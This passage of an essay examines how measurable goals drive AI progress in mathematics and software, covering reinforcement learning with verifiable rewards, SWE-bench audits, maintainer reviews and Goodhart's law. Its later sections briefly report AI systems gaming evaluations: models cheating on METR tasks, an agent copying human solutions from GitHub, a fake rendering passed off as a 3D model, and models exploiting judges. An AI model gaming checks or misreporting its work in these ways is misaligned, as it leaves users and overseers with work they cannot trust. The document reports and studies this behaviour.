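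Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Some of the invented words in GPT-3's tests were probably not in its training data, but that data included countless examples of people defining a word and then using it. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether their model learned a task from the examples or recognised one from training. The difference is decisive for Chollet, but it may not matter to someone who wants a useful assistant. The loss can't be used to tell the two apart. Kaplan and colleagues found that when the loss fell on their own web text, it also fell on books and Wikipedia, but all of these are ordinary human writing, and a model could keep improving on them through local generalisation alone.

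## Mathematics and code: training on answers a computer can check

A language model can lower its next-word loss by imitating wrong solutions as well as right ones, because people write both. Developers can add a stricter test in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the model's answers. They then train the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones. Much of the progress in AI reasoning since late 2024 has come from such training. Two researchers have drawn rules from its success that closely resemble Chollet's 2019 explanation.

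### Wei's rule and Karpathy's

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid quickly. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. It is easy to propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

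These examples come from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, published in July 2025. Wei, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, proposed a rule: how easily developers can teach a task to an AI system is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five conditions for a verifiable task:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
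- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem, and not only to pass or fail them.

People can make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check the answers in advance, such as an answer key for a competition problem or a good set of tests for a program.

Wei gives no scale for ease or for verifiability, so "proportional" can't be taken literally. He goes further than Chollet, who never said that a good measure was enough, by predicting that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify, and that it will solve those meeting all five conditions within a few years. His historical evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark that is hard to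 verify would be unlikely to become popular, so most popular benchmarks would be verifiable whether or not the rule were true. His argument about causes is better. A neural network learns most when training can adjust it many times and each adjustment carries a lot of information, and quick, reliable checks make both possible.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argues that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the work as explicit rules, as with bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, the best predictor is whether somebody can verify the work. An AI system has to be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Chollet's coffee-making robot cannot practise like this, because somebody has to clean up before the next attempt. *Faster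 AI, Uneven Frontier* quotes a figure from the 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

Karpathy also allows for successes that Chollet's "only" would exclude. A model may become good at an unverifiable task by imitating people or by generalising from other training, though he considers both weaker and less certain.

Under both rules, the training algorithm uses the score, perhaps millions of times, whereas Chollet described researchers using a score to judge whether their field is advancing. A contest such as CASP, which scores a few dozen proteins every two years, can measure a field's progress very well but produces far too few scores for training.

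### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, writing out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
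2. A program checks each final answer. For mathematics it may compare the answer with a key, and for code it may run tests. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the words of the better attempts more likely and the words of the worse attempts less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

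The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a popular way of doing the third step in 2024, called group relative policy optimisation. If attempt i has a reward of r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards each right answer more strongly than it pushes it away from each wrong one. If only one of the eight attempts were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rarer success has a larger effect.

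If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average will fail all eight about two thirds of the time. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail all eight more than 99% of the time. The method therefore depends on the model already being able to solve some of the problems.

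The checker usually checks only the final answer, so it rewards a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right answer as much as a sound proof. It must also be given the answer. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim points out that "verifiable" covers two situations. Sometimes a program can check a solution to the problem people actually want solved, as when it tests whether eleven hexagons fit inside a larger one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind by proposing solutions, scoring them and modifying the best. But for a competition problem, checking an answer without the key is nearly as hard as finding it. Developers therefore train models on questions that people have already answered, hoping the models will do well on others.

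Wei remarks that AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to a single valuable problem without harm, because the goal is only to solve that problem. The shortcuts Chollet describes are therefore harmless there. Training with an answer key is useful only if it produces some generalisation, since the answers to the training problems are already known.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what the reward taught it

DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for a simple format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek added worked examples and other kinds of training for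 the full R1 model.

Adding an automatic check raised the score more than fourfold within weeks, while the network, its size and its data stayed the same. This is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in the history of speech recognition or protein folding. Other laboratories soon got similar results with smaller models.

Some of the gain, however, had little to do with checking answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, with correct rewards, and its score on a set of 500 competition problems rose by 29.1 percentage points. With random rewards, it still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards can't have taught the model mathematics, because they don't depend on whether an answer is right, and they did not work on models from other families. Presumably the Qwen model already had useful habits, such as reasoning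 in the style of computer code, and almost any training of this sort brought them out.

Contamination is another possible reason for large gains. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) check for it by giving a model only part of a test question. A model that can supply the rest has probably seen the question in training, so its score measures memory. They also re-ran several well-known models under matched conditions, and some reported advances shrank or vanished. For one small model, the reported and reproduced AIME scores differed by almost 8 points, or two to three questions on the 30-question 2024 exam. They still consider the training effective, but would treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until someone repeats the comparison fairly.

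### New ability or better selection?

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it becomes far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it could already solve the problem before training. To test whether training lets a model solve new problems, researchers give it many attempts at each problem before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once. They call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

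Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained versions overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training had made the models favor solutions they already tended to produce and lose some of the rarer ones. Tu and colleagues cite theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that a model usually loses more possible solutions through such training than it gains.

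Other experiments found that training did add to what the model could do. Tu and colleagues describe one called ProRL, which trained for much longer than usual and periodically reset the reference point that the model had to stay close to. The trained model produced solutions that sampling from the original model did not, and the gains were largest where the original had been weakest. Another experiment found that the group-relative method tends to reinforce answers that were already likely. With an added bonus for correct but unlikely answers, the model proved more theorems when it had several attempts.

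Counting right answers can be misleading, because with enough attempts a model may reach a right number by bad reasoning. This makes the untrained version look better than it is. When researchers also require a valid chain of reasoning, the trained model's advantage often grows. Tu and colleagues lean towards the view that long and careful training can broaden a model's abilities, at least in subjects that its earlier training covered well. The typical short run seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable.

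This only partly supports Chollet's explanation. Training on a measurable goal made rare successes dependable, and for most purposes a system has to be dependable to count as successful. But the model first had to succeed occasionally, and that ability came from training to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text.

### Research mathematics in 2026

The AIME is far too easy for current models. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the organisers certified as a gold-medal result. It worked in ordinary language and within the human contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean.

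FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, uses much harder problems. Even the research-level problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, have definite answers that a program can check.

Most research in mathematics produces proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. OpenAI tried all ten and explained in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs, unlike short answers, are hard to judge without expert review.

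Writing the proofs in Lean is a way round this, because a computer can then check them. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covered long-standing open problems. According to Quartz (2026), all ten came with complete Lean proofs.

On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger and less thoroughly checked release of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking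 by ChatGPT Pro.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that one. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted has not endorsed the findings.

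If most of the results hold up, the model has gone well beyond problems with known answers. It is hard to say how far, because OpenAI released statistics on the number of problems attempted but not the problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked for those too. A list of them would also be the best available evidence on Wei's rule, because it would show whether the model did worse on problems whose solutions are harder to check.

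A correct Lean proof may still prove something slightly different from what the author intended, because somebody has to translate the original question into Lean. Alperen Keles, a programmer whose earlier essay on verification Wei recommends, makes this objection to systems that translate mathematics automatically, which have to guess when the original statement is imprecise.

### Elementary questions that models still get wrong

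While one model was producing hundreds of manuscripts, others still made mistakes on questions for children. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a benchmark to measure such mistakes. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The company also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

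Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model answers correctly every time, even when the wording varies slightly. This is much harder than being right on average. If a model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only 59% of the time. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out that the exam is Google's own and not an independent evaluation.

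The colours of the letters on a sign are as easy to check as the answer to an AIME question. So is the answer to whether someone should walk to a car wash 50 metres away, given that they need to bring the car. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* recounts Karpathy's surprise that models which excel at code and mathematics can get the car wash question wrong. If ease of checking alone decided what AI can do, these questions should have been among the first that models learned to answer.

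Karpathy says that companies build training exercises where rewards are easy to obtain, so the gains are concentrated there. But it would also be easy to write a million questions about coloured letters. It seems more likely that few developers thought this worth doing until recently, whereas competition mathematics brought prestige and code brought customers. Google reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam's questions in the six months before its launch. We would expect this if the questions were always learnable and had only lacked attention, though general improvements in the models could also explain it.

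### Easy to check and still unsolved

Factoring large numbers is a more direct counterexample to Wei's rule, and Keles uses it to argue that verification is not enough. A computer can check that 8,633 = 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Finding the two primes takes more work, and nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers for numbers hundreds of digits long. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difficulty.

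Keles's explanation is that a wrong answer gives no clue to a better one. A guess of 83 × 104 gives 8,632, which misses the target by 1, but neither factor is right or close in any useful sense. In chess or programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts shows which choices helped. He therefore amends the rule to say that AI improves where there is "verifiable progress".

Mathematicians have much faster methods than trying every possibility, so he overstates the case a little when he suggests that nobody has found anything essentially better. Those methods are still too slow for the largest numbers in use. His point about feedback is sound, and the group-relative advantage shows why. A competition answer is also either right or wrong, but a model can learn from the problem as long as some of its attempts succeed. On a 600-digit number, all eight attempts will fail, and so will millions more.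 Developers could start with small numbers and work up, but the model would need to find a pattern that also holds for large ones, and there may not be one.

Wei could reply that factoring fails his fifth condition, because nobody can rank the wrong answers. He could also reply that his prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". The second reply risks being circular, like any appeal to difficulty, but mathematicians' centuries of attempts are at least independent evidence that factoring is hard.

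### Knowledge as a second condition

Chollet has amended the explanation. In January 2026, he, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that current methods can reliably automate a kind of task, with no new science, if the task provides feedback that a program can verify and the model's initial training text covers the necessary knowledge well enough. They cite mathematics and competitive programming, where AI systems reached the top level in 2025. Both have exact checks, and the web contains an enormous number of worked solutions.

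The second condition fits how the training works. A model that has read nothing relevant will hardly ever succeed by chance, so its groups of attempts contain no successes to reinforce. Chollet and colleagues argue that people's reasoning depends much less on how much they know about the subject. They add that gathering the knowledge and building the checker cost money. What AI can do at a given time therefore depends partly on what somebody was willing to pay for.

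In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans shows that gaps in knowledge could produce uneven ability even if every task were equally easy to check. He represents tasks as points on a line and supposes that a model knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest. In the middle of a gap of length X, the variance of the error is X/4, so large errors are more likely in longer gaps.

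He illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the average span under the walker is 6.8 metres. In the same way, a user meets a model's weak spots more often than a count of them would suggest. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Similarly, a larger model would make smaller errors everywhere but remain just as uneven.

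Gans assumes this picture without testing it against particular systems, but it still gives a reason not to treat every uneven result as support for Wei. The two explanations predict different results for tasks that are easy to check but rare in the training text. Tu and colleagues cite a comparison by Cheng and others (2025) that includes such tasks. Models improved in mathematics, code and science even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other subjects. For logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables, which are rarer in the training text, meaningful gains came from practice on those same tasks. Coverage therefore seems to have affected how widely the benefits spread, but thin coverage did not prevent models from learning tasks they could practise.

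### Does the gain carry over?

Karpathy hopes that training on checkable tasks will also improve a model at others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. The tests ranged from science questions to planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had gained little at other tasks. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, whereas training the model to copy worked solutions often made it forget general skills.

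This suggests that practice on problems with checkable answers teaches models something broader than imitation does. But most of the other subjects in the study also had answers that a program could score, so the study is weaker evidence about advice, strategy or good prose, where Karpathy expects models to lag.

Some side effects do carry over, including unwelcome ones. The usual reward gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model is never penalized for guessing. Tu and colleagues found that an ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%), so the training had made the model more likely to answer but no more accurate.

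Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, because a version trained only to copy another model's reasoning left 76 questions unanswered. The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek's ordinary V3. But R1 was more accurate on the shared questions, with 34.6% correct against 27.5%, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. Developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance when that is the right response, but someone first has to notice that the score leaves this out. In programming, the corresponding danger is that the tests accept bad code.

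### Rubrics and model judges

For a task without an exact answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A rubric for advice to someone with chest pain might give five points for telling the person to call an ambulance, two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus four for recommending a potentially dangerous medicine. A second language model grades each answer against the rubric, and training proceeds as before, with the total score as the reward.

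Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method scored up to roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than training in which a judge gave each answer an overall mark. So the method can work well beyond mathematics and code. But HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge, so the training resembles the test. A higher score shows that the model meets more of the criteria doctors thought to include, but it is less certain that patients would be better off.

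Model judges are also easier to mislead than a program that compares two numbers. Tu and colleagues report that small changes, such as the order of the options or the position of the instructions, can shift a judge's scores by as much as the improvements researchers announce. Other work has shown that people can manipulate judges deliberately. Training reinforces whichever of a model's thousands of attempts earn a reward, so the model can learn to exploit the same weaknesses without anyone intending it. In Wei's terms, a rubric helps meet the first condition by getting people to agree on what counts, but a noisy judge makes the fourth harder to meet.

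Lipton's 2016 example of the doctor relied on the lack of any agreed number for how well a patient has been treated. A rubric supplies a number, but some group of people has to choose the weights, so the disagreement Lipton described is now about how to write the rubric.

### The cost of checking

Economists have begun to treat measurability as the main thing separating the work machines will do from the work people will keep. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls slowly, if at all, because it takes human time and experience. They use the term "measurability gap" for the growing difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

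Their model sorts work by the cost of automating it and the cost of checking it. Where both are low, companies can automate safely. Where automation is expensive and checking is affordable, people continue to do the work. Where both are too expensive, the work depends on skills that nobody can put into words. They worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because a company may still profit from automating them while unnoticed mistakes harm other people. They note that the first popular AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds.

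This theory has few measurements behind it, and its definition of "measurable" is looser than Wei's. A user can tell in seconds whether a picture is pleasing, but another user may disagree, so such a task fails Wei's first condition. The model also reverses the order in Wei's rule, under which a task has to be easy to verify before AI becomes good at it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to produce a great deal of work that nobody can easily verify, and OpenAI's October manuscripts are an early example. An average result took three hours of computing, while specialists may need months to review a major proof.

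Automatic checking could narrow the gap in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint, the company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If those figures are typical, a formal check adds about a fifth to the time, and mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one. Business plans and medical treatments have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks formal proofs.

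## Software engineering: passing the tests and doing the job

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but it usually checks software by running it on examples. Programmers write tests that run part of a program and compare the result with the one they expect. A program can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried, or be so tangled that the next programmer can't safely change it. Companies use such tests to compare language models and to train them through reinforcement learning. If the measurability explanation is right, models should improve faster at what the tests cover than at the rest of the job.

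### How SWE-bench scores a fix

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users can report a fault or request a feature by opening an issue. Anyone can then propose a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these records. They started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

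The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, on average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The human repairs changed 33 lines on average. The model's change must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and must keep passing, to show that the repair hasn't broken something else. If any test fails, the problem counts as unsolved, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

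One of the problems concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had called one of its functions to find every x whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it. A model tried to fix this as follows.

1. The model reads the complaint, finds the function and adds a rule that 0 is a solution whenever the remainder is 0.
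2. The benchmark's software applies this change to the old code and runs the tests that used to fail.
3. It also runs the tests that used to pass, in case the new rule has spoiled other results.

Models often write the correct rule and still fail at step 2. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the programmer who fixed the missing zero fixed two other faults in the same function at the same time. The hidden tests cover all three repairs, but the issue the model receives describes only one.

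### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. It could not browse the code, so a simple search program chose files for it and often missed every file that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 still solved only 4.8%, so the poor search explains little of the low score. Its successor, Claude 3 Opus, reached 3.8% with the same search program. Later systems are agents that open files, run code and correct their own mistakes, so the software around the models improved along with the models.

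In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published 500 that they considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. The top score on this set was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. The early scores are from the larger and messier set, so they aren't exactly comparable with these. But Claude 2 had solved only 3% of a selection of more self-contained problems, which suggests that the choice of problems explains little of the rise.

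### OpenAI's audits

Progress had slowed by February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark was the cause. It audited the 138 of the 500 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

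In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One issue is a request to make a diagram-drawing program show the types that programmers have written into their code. The tests require a new function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour, as in the SymPy problem, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

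The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed. If solving any of the 82 requires luck or prior knowledge, the highest honest score is about 84%, three points above the record.

Some models did have prior knowledge of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or issues almost word for word, and Gemini could do so from a problem's ID alone.

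Faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. A fixed set of faulty tests can't make scores rise from year to year, but contamination can if newer models have seen more of the answers. OpenAI concluded that recent gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting scores. The last few points of progress are therefore the least trustworthy. The audit did not measure how much of the climb from 2% to 75% came from memorization, so it does not show that the climb was an illusion.

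OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, leading models went from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

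Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro are too lax, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of faults. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

### What maintainers would accept

Even faultless tests would leave out some of what maintainers care about. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none could be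 merged as it stood.

Four of the 15 passed all the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had faults in formatting or similar conventions. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a pull request, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task. The estimates were rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

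For a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR hired four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%.

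After this correction, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Many rejections were for poor code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, for example. Other repairs broke another part of the program or did not properly fix the issue, faults that the tests should have caught.

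Maintainers' reasons for rejecting repairs changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which it had passed without fixing the issue. The acceptance rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many repairs that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

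The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. One reason it studied the gap was that open-source developers in an earlier trial had worked more slowly with AI than without it, at a time when leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

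### How to count cheating

METR also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. METR did not consider the figures robust.

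The model behaved the same way in all three calculations, so the scoring rule alone accounts for a more than twentyfold difference. Cheated attempts could be excluded because they don't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, or counted as failures because an employer who receives a faked result still doesn't have the work. METR had faced a simpler version of this problem in 2025, when it excluded several attempts because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

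### From code to finished work

Researchers can also measure how much software reaches users. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads had not risen to match. Some of the extra code may therefore have gone into unreleased work, and some of the extra releases may have attracted few users.

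Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model that could explain part of the gap between activity and releases. The human effort H in a task made up of E decisions is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where ν is the share of decisions that the AI system can't predict from what it already knows, so that a person has to specify them. The other terms are the effort per decision spent on verifying the work, correcting it and dividing it into pieces. Suppose ν is 0.2 and the other three add up to 0.3. Perfect tests and perfect agents could remove the 0.3 and cut human effort by 60%, but a person would still have to decide what the software should do. In the SymPy problem, for instance, no amount of checking would have told the model about the two faults missing from the issue. Liang concedes that the model assumes this proportionality and does not prove it.

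*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, introduced a broader test of whether AI can complete whole freelance jobs. The test uses real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives the median time per project as 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the system succeeds only if they judge its work at least as good.

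In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Scale Labs' latest scores are 21.25% for Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project.

Better harnesses contributed to this rise. In the July tests, a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or reached the spending limit, which was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The index also covers much more than software, so a score of 21% doesn't mean that AI fails at four fifths of programming jobs. Even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace a profession, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much of what professionals do (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value"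 benchmarks tell us?*).

Paying people to judge every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to agree with human verdicts on older models. The automatic judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, much as scores on the reused ImageNet photographs did. Judging this work often means opening it in professional software, which AI agents do poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a judge has to open the model to notice that the picture doesn't show it.

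### Four types of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four types, according to why a measure stops tracking the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these types, and each matches some of the findings on software and freelance work.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for things unrelated to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. METR's results with maintainers fit this pattern. Code that passes the tests is more likely to be good, but the tests don't cover readability or the project's conventions.

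In an **extremal** failure, the measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The automatic judge of freelance work gave weak models scores that matched people's, but gave stronger models more than double the right score. Similarly, at the top of SWE-bench Verified, once models have solved most of the sound problems, further gains have to come from the faulty ones.

In the **causal** case, somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, training on the published answers raises a benchmark score without making the model a better programmer. The figures on releases are probably another example. When people wrote all the code, busy projects usually made progress, because the same work produced both the activity and the releases. AI can increase the activity without doing the rest of the work a release requires.

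In the **adversarial** type, the system under test games the measure, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said its experiments probably would not capture such behaviour, because the models were not powerful enough to adopt adversarial strategies.

Tests that reject correct repairs fit none of the four. They would be wrong even if nobody had tried to score well on them, so they are a failure of construct validity.

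The harm these failures do depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors are normally distributed, so that very large ones are extremely rare, Goodhart's law holds only in a weak form. For example, if G and ξ are independent, normal and equally variable, systems that score ten points above average on M will average five points above the mean on G. But if huge errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among top scorers a higher M can mean a lower G. METR's findings look like the weak form, since maintainers accepted more repairs as test scores rose.

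### Do better tests close the gap?

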